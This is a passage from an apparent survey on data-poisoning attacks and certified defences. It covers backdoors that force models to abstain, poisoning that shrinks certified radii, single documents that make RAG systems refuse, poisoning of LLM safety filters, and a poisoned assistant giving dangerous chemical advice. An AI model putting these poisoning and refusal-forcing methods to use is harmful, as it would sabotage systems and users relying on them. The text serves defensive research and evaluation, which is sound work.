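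The data-only attack added 600 poisoned images, equal to 1% of the training set. The table shows its effect on networks produced by provable training, in which the developer trains a network specifically to earn certificates.

| Perturbation size ε | Triggered images certified, no attack | Triggered images certified, after poisoning | Ordinary images certified, after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
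| 0.01 | 98.2% | 49.2% | 98.4% |
| 0.02 | 97.2% | 33.8% | 97.2% |
| 0.03 | 96.5% | 45.9% | 96.3% |
| 0.04 | 95.7% | 84.7% | 95.6% |
| 0.05 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

At ε = 0.05 the attack barely reduced the number of certificates, but accuracy on triggered images, averaged across all five networks, was 8.8%, about the same as random guessing. The network trained for ε = 0.05 therefore almost certainly gave certified wrong answers to most triggered images instead of abstaining. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that provable training rewards wide gaps between classes so strongly that, when the labels carry no information, the network learns to predict an arbitrary label by a wide margin.

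According to the paper's abstract, 1% poison can make a model unavailable for up to 100% of triggered inputs. In the MNIST results for the data-only attack, certified robustness fell to zero only where it was already low. With adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images, the certifier covered 33.8% of triggered images at ε = 0.04 before the attack and none afterwards. A system that required certification at that ε would have refused two thirds of these inputs even before the attack. The drop from 97.2% to 33.8% is better evidence of what the attack can do to a usable system.

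In a separate test with ordinary training, a smaller dose of 0.5% poison was enough to reduce certified robustness on triggered images from 88.3% to 8.9% at ε = 0.02. On German traffic signs, the attack cut the certified share of triggered images from 83.0% to 40.8% for a provably trained network at ε = 0.005. The effect was weaker on a larger network with six convolutional layers, where the certifier covered 50% of ordinary images and 32% of triggered ones at ε = 0.003. At ε = 0.01 it covered none, with or without poison.

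### What the refusals cost

Some fallbacks keep the system running but give worse answers, such as a simple hand-written rule. Others keep the quality of the answers but cost more or take longer, such as human review. Lorenz and colleagues describe both effects with the abstention rate a, the share of inputs that go to the fallback:

total utility = (1 − a) · model utility + a · fallback utility

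total cost = model cost + a · fallback cost.

The system always runs the model first, so abstaining saves none of the resources needed to run it. If the model is right 95% of the time and the fallback rule used after abstentions is right 70% of the time, raising the abstention rate from 3% to 60% lowers overall accuracy from about 94% to 80%. This calculation assumes the model's own accuracy stays fixed, but in the data-only attack, accuracy on triggered images also collapsed, so the real loss could be larger.

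One of their examples is an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends uncertified ones to human reviewers. Suppose it receives 10,000 apps a day, its reviewers can handle 500, and its certifier performs as in the table at ε = 0.02. Ordinary submissions then produce 280 reviews a day. If an attacker submits another 1,000 apps a day that carry the trigger, 662 of them need review. The backlog then grows by 442 apps a day, and after a week it holds more than six days' work. About 330 triggered apps a day would use up the reviewers' spare capacity.

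If an automatic scan costs a tenth of a cent and a review costs $2, the average cost per app rises from about 6 cents to 17 cents. The delay may do more harm than the expense, and it also affects honest developers whose apps are uncertified. The cost formula leaves out the delay because it includes no limit on the fallback's capacity.

An attacker could also overwhelm the reviewers without poisoning anything, by submitting junk inputs that no model would certify. But a backdoor has the advantage of working on inputs that look normal, including other people's. Lorenz and colleagues imagine an attacker who puts the trigger into a code library that many apps use, or sticks it on a road sign so that passing cars return control to their drivers.

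Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against backdoors. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean data and then briefly retrains the network. Pruning three quarters of the neurons in one layer this way raised certified robustness on triggered images from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% on ordinary images. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small change that would send every image to the same label, and it found nothing because this backdoor has no target label. Trojan network detection looks for a sharp rise in the score of some class, but the trigger affected all the scores about equally. These results cover only defences designed for misclassification. A developer who suspected this attack could look for groups of similar training images with contradictory labels, but Lorenz and colleagues did not test this.

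### Shrinking the radius of a whole class

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, attacked all the images of one class, with no trigger. Their target was the method of Cohen and colleagues, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The certified radius, here a distance between images, is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

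where σ is the strength of the noise, p and q are the shares of votes for the two leading labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.32, while a vote of 60% to 40% gives only 0.06. An attacker can therefore destroy most of the certificate without changing the winner.

The poisons keep their correct labels and look normal, since no pixel in a CIFAR-10 image changes by more than 0.03. The attacker finds the changes by solving two nested problems. The inner one simulates how the developer would train a model on the current poison. The outer one adjusts the poison to make the average certified radius of the target class as small as possible.

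A one-dimensional case shows why this works. Suppose the training examples of two equally large classes are centred on 0 and 10, and a simple linear classifier puts its boundary halfway, at 5. If the attacker shifts the first class's training examples so that they are centred on −2, the boundary moves to 4. A test example still at 0 is now 4 away from the boundary instead of 5. Mehra and colleagues prove that, when the permitted shift is small, the best attack on such a classifier is to move every poisoned example as far as possible from the other class.

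They relied on experiments for neural networks. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 ship images with σ = 0.25 and three ways of training the network that classifies the noisy copies.

| Training method | Average radius, clean | Average radius, poisoned | Certified and correct, clean | Certified and correct, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 0.52 | 0.06 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER (maximizes the radius) | 0.59 | 0.38 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
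| SmoothAdv (adversarial images) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

Across all of Mehra and colleagues' main experiments, including those on MNIST, the average radius fell by about 25% to 89%. An image counts as certified here if its radius is above zero. They assign a radius of zero to both abstentions and wrong labels, so the figures don't show how many images the system would have abstained on and how many it would have mislabeled.

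The poison weakened the proof and also made the models easier to attack. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the average change needed to fool the smoothed classifier fell from 1.75 to 0.13. The poison also worked when the developer used a different training method or a larger network than the attacker had assumed. Heavy regularization was an unattractive defence because it reduced the average radius of noise-trained models on MNIST from 1.48 to 0.85 even without poison.

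A developer who tests only for wrong labels could easily miss this threat. Mehra and colleagues tried poison designed to ruin the accuracy of ordinary training. It reduced a standard network's accuracy on ships from 92.7% to 0.4%, but a network trained on noisy images lost less than one percentage point. This robust training did not solve the problem when they aimed the poison at the certificates instead.

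### Forced refusals in language models and agents

Later experiments forced refusals in systems without certificates of this kind. In a retrieval system, a language model answers questions using documents found by searching a database. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, added a single document to the database to stop the system from answering a chosen question. Their main method blocked answers to between 28% and 73% of the questions the system had previously answered, depending on the model and the data. The system never retrieved these documents for the other test questions. A document built against one model seldom worked on another, with success rates of 0% to 19% among six small and medium-sized models.

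Models with higher scores on existing safety tests tended to be easier to block. Shafran and colleagues suggest that these tests partly reward reluctance to answer, which the attack exploits. Requiring a larger certified radius for an answer similarly protects answers against more poisoning but makes it easier to force the system to abstain.

Safety filters trained on new attacks are vulnerable too. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) made such a filter reject up to 100% of harmless queries of a chosen kind by poisoning 1% of its training data.

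In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) measured the cost of forced refusals in an agent that schedules machine maintenance. Their monitor compares a machine's predicted remaining life with its recent history and calls a human planner if the prediction is physically implausible. They altered the sensor readings, without any poisoning, and made the monitor call the planner on 96.1% of queries. Labour for these calls came to $43 per decision. On clean data, the system called the planner for 8% of decisions, and labour came to $3.60 of a total cost of $6.90 per decision. The labour figures fit the cost formula of Lorenz and colleagues with a fallback cost of about $45 per call.

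Attackers may not need false labels to force abstentions. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies learners that receive a mix of randomly drawn examples and examples injected by an attacker. All the labels are truthful, so checking them for errors would not stop the attack. The paper calls a randomly drawn example attackable if some set of injected examples would make the learner abstain on it, and it bounds how many such examples there can be.

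### Whether a refusal is safer than an error

The usual defence of abstention is that a refusal does less harm than a mistake, which is clearly true in the maintenance example. A missed failure costs $50,000 in ConfGuard's cost model, so a $45 call to a planner is worthwhile whenever it averts a risk of failure above 0.09%. When the researchers attacked both the sensors and the agent's documents, the undefended agent cost $1,065 per decision, whereas forced escalation costs $43, provided there are enough planners to take the calls.

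*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) gives a more general argument. It models a decision-maker facing people who may alter their own features to get a better result. If the decision-maker chooses optimally when to abstain, having the option never leaves them worse off, however large the penalty for abstaining, because they could always choose never to abstain. But a fixed rule such as "answer only when certified" need not be optimal, especially if the operator set it without considering that someone might trigger it deliberately. The result also concerns only the decision-maker's own interests, and a refusal may harm someone else.

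A loan applicant sent into a long review may lose the house they wanted to buy, while the bank loses only a fee. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) shows how a dishonest lender could exploit this. The lender trains its model to be unsure about a chosen group of people while still predicting correctly, then calls their cases "uncertain" instead of rejecting them. No outside attacker is involved, but the applicants suffer the same harm as if a poisoner had removed their certificates. The paper proposes an audit that compares the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. An auditor would need examples that contain the trigger to catch a backdoor this way.

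People also disagree about whether forced refusals are easy to notice. Arunkumar and colleagues argue that such an attack is "loud", because an operator will see that the agent is escalating nearly everything. They suggest alarms and limits on the escalation rate but did not test either. Shafran and colleagues argue the opposite for retrieval systems, where models often decline to answer and nobody can fact-check a refusal. Both can be right, because it depends on how many refusals the attacker needs. Overloading a review team takes hundreds, which will show up in the statistics. Delaying a rival's payment or hiding one bad review may take only one, so an attacker who chooses a specific target can succeed without visibly raising the abstention rate. A strict limit on escalations would also leave the operator with uncertified inputs that no human will check.

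### How far a partition vote limits the attack

Lorenz and colleagues call for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. For poisoning certificates, partition ensembles already offer such a guarantee for individual inputs. If an input's clean radius is at least 2t, the system still answers after any t poisons. This also holds for inputs with a trigger, as long as the radius is that of the triggered image. The unattacked MNIST networks certified about as many images with the white square as without it. If the square has similarly little effect on a clean ensemble, adding it would do the defender little harm.

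Even with 1,200 partitions, the system can guarantee an answer against at most 300 poisons, half the 600 used in the MNIST attack, and only if the vote is nearly unanimous.

An attack beyond that limit may still fail, and random labels are an inefficient way to attack a vote. Suppose a poisoned base classifier that had voted for the winner now votes for a random one of ten classes. It has a one in ten chance of staying with the winner and the same chance of moving to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. Otherwise it narrows the margin by one. The average is one vote per poisoned classifier, half the worst case that DPA's certificate allows for. Giving every poison the runner-up's label would be more effective. Lorenz and colleagues tested neither attack on a partition ensemble.

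The 2t guarantee also applies to PECAN, which combines a partition vote with proofs against triggers, because each poison lowers its radius by at most one. The system will therefore still answer an input after t poisons if the input's PECAN radius on clean data was at least 2t. Few inputs will meet this condition when t is large, since PECAN left most malware without a certified answer even when the required radius was only t.

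If refusing to answer is itself harmful, an operator can drop the certificate requirement and let DPA return its label whether or not it is certified. An attacker then can't force a refusal and has to change the label, but this takes fewer poisons than it would if the system gave only certified answers.

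## Guarantees that cover many inputs at once

Counting uncertified inputs can overstate the damage an attacker can do to a test set, because the poisons that change one prediction may not change another. A collective certificate avoids this by bounding how many test predictions a single poisoned training set can change.

### Three photographs and five votes

Suppose five base classifiers, each trained on its own partition, vote on three photographs of cats.

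| Photograph | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Classifier 4 | Classifier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog |
| B | dog | dog | cat | cat | cat |
| C | cat | dog | dog | cat | cat |

Each of the three photographs gets three votes for "cat" and two for "dog", so the ensemble classifies them all correctly. One poison can change the answer on any one photograph by switching one of its "cat" votes to "dog". All three certified radii are therefore 0, and the certified fraction at a budget of one poison is 0%.

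But no single poison changes all three answers. Switching classifier 1 changes A and C, classifier 2 changes only A, classifier 3 changes A and B, and classifier 4 or 5 changes B and C. At least one photograph always stays correct, so the worst-case accuracy is at least 33%. No particular photograph is guaranteed to stay correct, because that depends on which classifier the attacker switches.

With two poisons the advantage disappears. The attacker can choose from ten pairs of classifiers, and seven of those pairs change all three answers.

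### The integer program

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) formulates this search as an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. In the simplest case, each poison reaches one of k base classifiers. Let a_j be 1 if the attacker poisons classifier j's data and 0 if not, so the a_j add up to at most t.

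For a given input and rival class, let d_j be the number of votes by which classifier j can narrow the winner's lead. It is 2 if the classifier votes for the winner, 1 if it votes for a third class, and 0 if it already votes for the rival. With W votes for the winner and R for the rival, the rival can take first place if

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_k d_k > W − R.

If the rival wins ties, equality is enough. The program looks for the values of a_j that change the most predictions. The d_j differ from input to input, but the same a_j apply to every input because there is only one poisoned training set. To bound worst-case accuracy, the program counts only the inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly without the attack.

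Chen and colleagues prove that the bound is exact if all we know is how the classifiers vote and which examples each one was trained on. The bound still assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a base classifier. This assumption is stronger for many inputs than for one, because the attacker would have to dictate the classifier's answers on all the test images at once. The true worst-case accuracy may therefore be well above the bound.

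The program is NP-hard, but a computer can still solve it for small budgets by checking every choice of classifiers. With 50 classifiers, there are 19,600 ways to choose three and about 2.1 million ways to choose five, but more than ten billion ways to choose ten.

Chen and colleagues make larger cases tractable by splitting the test set into groups, solving the program for each group with the full budget, and adding up the results. The total is a valid bound because no poisoned training set can do more damage to a group than that group's worst case. It is looser than the exact answer because it lets the attacker use a different poison for each group. With groups of one image, it is the same as counting pointwise certificates. In the example with three photographs, any split removes the advantage over pointwise certificates, because one poison can change both photographs in a pair and another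 can change the one left over.

Given unlimited time, merging groups can only tighten the bound. But with a limit of two seconds per image, very large groups did worse on CIFAR-10 because the solver stopped far from the best answer. The best group size grew with the budget. In a test with 50 classifiers, it rose from 75 images at the smallest budget to 200 at a budget of 20 poisons.

### Hash bagging

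In ordinary bagging, some examples appear in more subsamples than others. With 50 subsamples that each hold 2% of CIFAR-10, each example appears in one subsample on average, but by chance a few of the 50,000 appear in six or more. An attacker who alters five of those may change the training data of over half the classifiers. Chen and colleagues' bound for such an ensemble guaranteed 3,335 correct predictions out of 10,000 at their smallest budget and none at five poisons.

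Their remedy, hash bagging, limits how many classifiers an example can affect. It starts with the same kind of hash partition as DPA. If the defender wants more classifiers than there are parts, a second hash function divides the whole training set again, and so on. An inserted or removed example changes at most one part for each hash function. With 20 parts and two hash functions, for example, one poisoned example affects at most 2 of 40 classifiers. If one hash function is enough, hash bagging is the same as DPA.

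Chen and colleagues conclude that collective certificates for ordinary bagging are stronger than the probabilistic ones of Jia and colleagues, but in this CIFAR-10 test that holds at the smallest budget and not at five poisons. The probabilistic method guaranteed 1,781 correct predictions at the smallest budget, fewer than the collective one. At five poisons it guaranteed 1,501, while the collective one guaranteed none. The probabilistic certificate applies to the vote over all possible subsamples, so an attacker can't exploit the particular subsamples that happened to be drawn.

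### How much the bound improves

The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for hash bagging on CIFAR-10 with 50 classifiers, each trained on a fiftieth of the data. Without poisoning, the ensemble classified 6,996 of 10,000 test images correctly. The last column shows how much the collective method reduced the bound on how many correct predictions an attacker could change.

| Budget, as a share of the 50 classifiers | Guaranteed correct, pointwise | Guaranteed correct, collective | Gain | Reduction in possible losses |
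|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,305 | 6,490 | 185 | 26.8% |
| 10% | 5,864 | 6,147 | 283 | 25.0% |
| 20% | 4,705 | 5,113 | 408 | 17.8% |
| 25% | 3,884 | 4,341 | 457 | 14.7% |
| 30% | 3,339 | 3,733 | 394 | 10.8% |
| 40% | 1,961 | 2,234 | 273 | 5.4% |
| 50% | 39 | 39 | 0 | 0% |

Five per cent of 50 is 2.5 poisons, which Chen and colleagues probably rounded up to three, since the pointwise figure of 63.05% is close to the 63.15% that Wang and colleagues report for DPA at three poisons.

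The collective figures come from the group method. When the solver was given the whole test set at once, it ran out of time and guaranteed only 6,410 correct predictions at the smallest budget. The exact values may therefore be higher than those in the table.

Electricity, a dataset for predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall, has only two classes, and the solver found exact answers within 100 seconds. With 20 classifiers and one poison, the bound on how many predictions could change fell by 40.1%, from 142 to 85. This is the largest relative improvement that Chen and colleagues report, but it amounts to only 57 predictions out of 10,000. With nine poisons, the improvement was 9.1%.

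To compare the two measures at one poison, Wang and colleagues consider every set of partitions the attacker could poison, count the correct predictions that are certain to survive, and take the lowest count. For DPA with k = 50 on CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy is 70.15%, the certified fraction is 67.85%, and the worst-case accuracy is at least 68.79%. The certified fraction therefore allows for 230 lost predictions, while one poisoned training set can destroy at most 136, a reduction of 41%. On German traffic signs, also with 50 classifiers, the bound on losses fell by about a third, from 1.19 to 0.81 percentage points.

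### Why the advantage shrinks

The relative advantage tends to shrink as the budget grows. Chen and colleagues explain that the number of possible attacks increases rapidly, so one of them is more likely to change most of the vulnerable predictions at once.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Pointwise certificates assume that every poison narrows the lead by two votes. If the attacker poisons t partitions at random, the average loss for each is 1 + m votes, where m is the lead as a share of all k votes. The attack therefore typically overcomes a lead if

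t(1 + m) > km.

With 50 classifiers and three poisons, this covers leads of up to about three votes, while the pointwise calculation allows for leads of up to six. With 20 poisons, the limits are about 33 and 40 votes. A large attack therefore changes most uncertified predictions even if the attacker doesn't choose the partitions carefully. Once the attacker controls more than half the classifiers, any choice of partitions changes every prediction, so a collective certificate gives no improvement over pointwise certificates.

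The absolute gain on CIFAR-10 grew at first, from 185 to 457 predictions, because the number of uncertified images rose faster than the relative advantage fell.

### Collective bounds without an ensemble

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gives a collective bound for very wide networks under label flips without using a vote. The method combines the attacker's flips, the training and all the predictions into one optimization problem. Like EnsembleCert, it uses the equivalence between very wide networks and kernel methods and is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

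Sabanayagam and colleagues found that flipping a single label in a small social network of karate club members can reduce a graph neural network's accuracy by 50%. Counting pointwise certificates overstates the damage much less when many predictions depend on the same label. They also found that for most of the network designs they tested, worst-case accuracy levelled off at intermediate budgets, so an attacker who has already caused some errors may need many more flips to cause more.

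The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues also gives a collective bound, since it can maximize the number of errors over a whole test set. Its version for targeted attacks maximizes the number of inputs that receive the labels the attacker wants. In all their experiments, which used very small models, existing methods based on looser approximations could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) instead bounds the set of model parameters that an attacker could produce. This bound is computed once and applies to every input. But if the defender then tests each input against the parameters in the set that are worst for that input, the total error count again combines errors that no single model would make together.

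### Several prompts, one budget

Ghitu and Wicker apply the same idea to language models. In their example, a poisoned assistant recommends a dangerous mixture of cleaning chemicals, and the user asks, "Are you sure?" The attack succeeds only if the model confirms its advice, so the attacker has to influence both replies with one set of poisons. Their certificate bounds how many replies to a set of prompts an attacker can change with a shared poisoning budget.

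They tested it on batches of 100 separate prompts rather than on conversations, using ensembles of 20 models. The gains were modest for stability, where any change counts as a success for the attacker. With five poisons, the share of first tokens with a guarantee rose from 45.23% to 54.42% for Gemma2-2B and from 70.21% to 71.57% for OLMo-1B.

For validity, where the attacker needs a particular harmful token, the reported guaranteed share at nine poisons rose from 26.19% to 95.50% for Gemma2-2B and from 54.78% to 99.00% for OLMo-1B.

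These validity figures are hard to reconcile with the certificate's assumptions. Nine poisons let the attacker dictate the votes of nine of the 20 models on every prompt. At seven poisons, about 34% of the Gemma2-2B prompts already lacked a separate guarantee. On such a prompt, a safe token might have 13 votes, with the other 7 scattered over other tokens and none for the harmful one. If the attacker makes nine randomly chosen models vote for the harmful token, the safe token drops to eight votes or fewer about 90% of the time, and the harmful token wins. One attack should therefore change the output on far more than 4.5% of the prompts.

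The printed formula may be part of the problem. It treats models that do not yet vote for the harmful token as impossible to switch, but the proof applies that restriction to models that already vote for it. The stability formula has the same reversal, yet the stability results are plausible, so the reversal may be only a misprint. Until someone recomputes the validity results, the stability figures are the better guide to the method's gains.

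The certificate takes the prompts as fixed, but in a real conversation the second prompt includes the model's first reply. If poisoning changes that reply, the base models vote on a different text, and the votes counted for the original conversation no longer apply.

### Attackers who need several errors

A global attack aims to change as many predictions as possible. Chen and colleagues call it "more general and critical" than an attack on one input. They argue that an attack on one input is a global attack on a test set of size one, that poisoned data affects every prediction, and that people believe the global attack is more harmful.

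The program generalizes the pointwise certificate, which it gives when run on one input. But a bound computed for 10,000 inputs can't replace 10,000 separate certificates. On CIFAR-10, the bound guarantees 185 additional correct predictions in total without certifying any additional individual image. An attacker who wants to change the prediction for one chosen image needs no more poison than before.

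Whether the global attack is more critical depends on what the attacker wants. One training set affects all predictions, but someone who needs a single loan approved gains nothing from errors on other applications, and those errors might expose the attack. Chen and colleagues offer no evidence that many errors are generally more harmful than one well-chosen error. They point out that most poisoning research tries to maximize the attack success rate, but that rate can be an average over separate attacks, as in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, who made new poisons for each target. In that case, a high average doesn't show that one training set can cause many errors.

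Between these extremes are attackers who need at least m errors among n inputs. A spammer may make a profit only if enough messages get through, and a thief may have to fool a face recognition system on several photographs in a row. Suppose the system classifies all n inputs correctly on clean data. Each kind of certificate rules out the attack under a different condition:

- Pointwise certificates rule it out if fewer than m of the inputs are uncertified.
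- A collective certificate rules it out if no training set within the budget can change m predictions at once.

In a partition vote, the conditions are identical for m = 1, so the collective certificate adds nothing, but for larger m it can rule out attacks that pointwise certificates cannot. In the example with three photographs, the pointwise certificates give no protection against one poison, but the collective bound shows that an attacker who needs all three errors will fail.

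On CIFAR-10 at the smallest budget, the pointwise count allows up to 691 lost predictions, while the collective bound allows at most 506. The collective bound therefore rules out an attack that needs 600 errors, which the pointwise certificates alone cannot do. Neither method rules out an attack that needs only 400. If some errors are worth more to the attacker than others, the defender can weight each input and bound the total weight of the errors instead of their number.

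Pointwise certificates also become more useful as m, the number of errors the attacker needs, grows. With ten independent CIFAR-10 targets and five poisons, the chance that these certificates alone stop the attacker is 15% if the attacker needs one error, 47% for two, 76% for three and 92% for four. An attacker who needs errors on all ten targets fails if even one is certified.

These odds are worse for the defender if the attacker can choose the ten images. The attacker would look for inputs that have narrow margins and depend on the same base classifiers, so that each poison counts against several inputs. Near-copies of one spam message would probably qualify. A collective certificate for such a group may be hardly better than the pointwise count, even if the certificate for the whole test set is clearly better.

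## Whether certified accuracy is the right summary

"Certified accuracy" has two meanings. Levine and Feizi use it for the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a given budget. Wang and colleagues renamed that share the "certified fraction" and used "certified accuracy" for a lower bound on accuracy over the whole test set after a single attack. Chen and colleagues also use "certified accuracy" for worst-case accuracy, and *Run-Off Election* adopted the term "certified fraction".

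The certified fraction is the probability that a randomly drawn input gets a correct answer that no attacker can change, even by spending the whole budget on that input. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy an attacker can force with one poisoned training set for all inputs. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* calls the certified fraction loose as a guarantee against attackers who want to lower overall accuracy. We can't tell from either number whether an attacker who chooses the target can find an input on which the attack succeeds.

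A reader who confuses pointwise with collective certified accuracy can mistake a change in counting for a better defence. Switching from pointwise to collective counting added 4.08 percentage points to Chen and colleagues' score for an ensemble of 50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 facing ten poisons, without any change to the ensemble. That is more than the 3.87 points that Finite Aggregation gained against ten poisons with 32 times as many classifiers.

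### The argument against an average

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, object to judging certificates by their average performance because an attacker may target one particular input. Their paper is about test-time attacks, which alter the input to a trained model, but the objection applies to poisoning certificates too.

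Certified accuracy is an average over test inputs, but attackers don't draw their targets at random. One can reply that the score is still a fair estimate for attackers who can't choose their target. It is also precise, since with 10,000 test images the sampling error on a score of 58.07% is about one percentage point either way. But that precision doesn't help against an attacker who looks for inputs without a certificate.

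Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do, but the certified fraction counts a misread stop sign the same as a misread parking sign. One defence of equal weights is that researchers have no agreed list of harms, and no single number can encode every attacker's aims. Equal weights also give everyone the same score for the same defence, which is a good reason to use them in a paper that compares methods. But an operator who knows which mistakes are dangerous has no reason to weight them all equally.

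The average also doesn't show which inputs lack protection. Papers usually report the certified fraction as a curve over many budgets, which is much more informative than one point. On German traffic signs, for example, DPA with 50 partitions certifies 82.32% of images against five poisons, compared with 46.16% for 100 partitions. At larger budgets the order reverses, with 100 partitions certifying 17.16% against 25 poisons and 50 partitions only 14.27% against 24. An abstract can still give just one point from the curve. The abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper reports a gain of "up to" 3.87 points on CIFAR-10, which is the largest gain on the curve, while the gain at 20 poisons is 0.57. Even a complete curve shows only how many inputs are certified at each budget, so two defences that protect different inputs can have the same curve.

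In one unusual case, reporting a single number loses no information about the radii. To tell handwritten 1s from 7s, Levine and Feizi clustered the training images into two groups without using the labels, then gave each of 13,007 base classifiers a single label. Each classifier only has to decide which group is which digit, so every test image gets the same radius of 5,952 label flips. The ensemble classified 95.5% of the test images correctly. An attacker gains nothing by comparing the radii of those images, though the other 4.5% are misclassified even without poisoning.

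The last premise is that the test set may not resemble the inputs an attacker cares about. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on certified robustness concentrates on improving overall scores on standard datasets, which are too uniform to predict well how a method will perform elsewhere. One reply is that researchers need common datasets to compare defences. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) points out that certified defences have progressed from toy problems to ImageNet, and argues that certification ends the cycle in which each new defence falls to a new attack. Shared scores make such progress visible, but they don't show that the defence with the best score on CIFAR-10 will be the best one for a bank's loan applications.

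The position paper also considers the reply that an incomplete guarantee is better than none. Cullen and colleagues accept this but warn of "security theatre", where users hear the word "guarantee" and neglect other safeguards. For example, a certified fraction of 58% at five poisons may sound as if every attack has at least a 58% chance of failing, which is true only if the attacker has no influence over the target.

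### Comparing certificates input by input

In *It's Simplex!*, Cullen and colleagues instead look at how a certificate behaves on each input. They studied randomized smoothing of images, where the radius for a given noise strength depends only on the vote shares of the leading classes. They could therefore compare formulas for the radius over every possible combination of shares, without a dataset. These combinations form a triangle, which is the "simplex" of the title.

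No formula gave the largest radius in every case. Cohen and colleagues' formula, the most popular, did best when two classes received nearly all the votes, but it gives no radius unless the top class gets more than half. A formula by Li and colleagues and a new one based on differential privacy, a theory of how much one change in the data can affect an output, can certify inputs whose votes are more spread out. The table shows the results for ImageNet with noise of strength 1.

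| Formula | Median radius | Images with a radius above 0.05 | Images for which it gives the largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 1.57 | 89% | 66% |
| Li and colleagues | 1.40 | 97% | 6% |
| New formula | 1.20 | 98% | 28% |

Ranking the formulas by median radius reverses the order given by the share of images with a radius above 0.05. These shares are not certified fractions, since the model classified only 43% of images correctly. A defender can also compute all three radii for each image and keep the largest, which adds less than 0.1 seconds per formula because the formulas all use the same votes.

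The comparison is somewhat unfair to the popular formula. Cohen and colleagues also proved a tighter version that uses the runner-up's share, but didn't use it in their experiments, and Cullen and colleagues followed them. With a vote of 45% to 15%, the popular formula gives no radius, while the tighter version gives 0.46 times the noise strength. The results are therefore better evidence that averages hide differences between inputs than that the new formula is needed.

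For poisoning, this kind of comparison works without a dataset only if the two certificates use the same votes. Defences that train different ensembles generally produce different votes, but a researcher can still compare their radii on each test input to see which inputs each defence protects better.

### Averaging the radii instead

Averaging the certified radii, counting wrong predictions as zero, would use more of the information. Researchers on test-time attacks have done this for years. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, surveyed the literature and found ten papers that adapted their models and claimed a new state of the art. Seven based the claim on the average radius alone.

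Sun and colleagues show that a useless classifier can have a higher average certified radius than an accurate one. Suppose images are split evenly between two classes. One classifier always predicts the first class, so it is right half the time with a unanimous vote. Another is right on every image with 90% of the vote. The radius that a method can prove grows with the number of noisy copies it examines, up to a limit set by the true vote share. With 50 copies per image, the constant classifier has the higher average radius, 0.565 compared with 0.544. It falls slightly behind with 100 copies but leads from 200 copies upwards.

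The average certified radius also favours easy images. In randomized smoothing, raising the correct class's share of the vote from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the radius as raising it from zero to 76%. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training methods that improved the average did so at the expense of hard images. Sun and colleagues achieved a record average on CIFAR-10 with a method that discards hard images during training and concentrates on easy ones. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of vote shares instead of the average.

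A DPA radius grows in proportion to the votes, so it doesn't reward easy images in quite the same way. But a constant classifier can still achieve a higher average radius than a useful one. If DPA has 1,000 partitions and always answers "airplane", it is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images, each with a radius of 500, so its average radius over all images is 50. An ordinary ensemble with 50 partitions can't average more than 25, however good it is. The certified fraction avoids this problem because an input counts only once, however large its radius.

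Certified accuracy at a given budget does not reflect changes in an input's certified radius that don't cross that budget. At a budget of five, raising an input's radius from 0 to 4 adds nothing to the score, while raising it from 4 to 5 counts in full. A developer tuning a defence for one budget therefore has reason to focus on inputs just below the threshold and neglect the weakest ones, which an attacker who can choose a target would try first.

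### Classes and groups

An average can also hide weak protection for a whole class. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 had high certified error on cats and dogs but relatively low error on cars and ships. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that as the noise increased, certified radii tended to grow, but the gap between the highest and lowest class accuracies widened. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) uses each input's certified radius to compare how well a model protects different groups.

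Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, try to improve the weakest class directly. They prove a bound on the highest class error that depends on the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, which records how often a model mistakes each class for each other class. Their training method keeps that eigenvalue small. They describe fairness in certified robustness as largely unexplored.

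All four of these papers concern test-time attacks, and the evidence on poisoning comes from systems without certificates. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) designed poisons to make a model classify groups differently, which an overall accuracy score may not reveal. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) tested two defences that try to limit the influence of suspicious training data, and found that poisoning still clearly reduced accuracy or fairness.

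The usual results for DPA average over all classes, which can hide large differences between them. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes, so a certified fraction of 58.07% is possible even if four classes have no certified images. The real differences are probably smaller, but the published average doesn't rule out this case.

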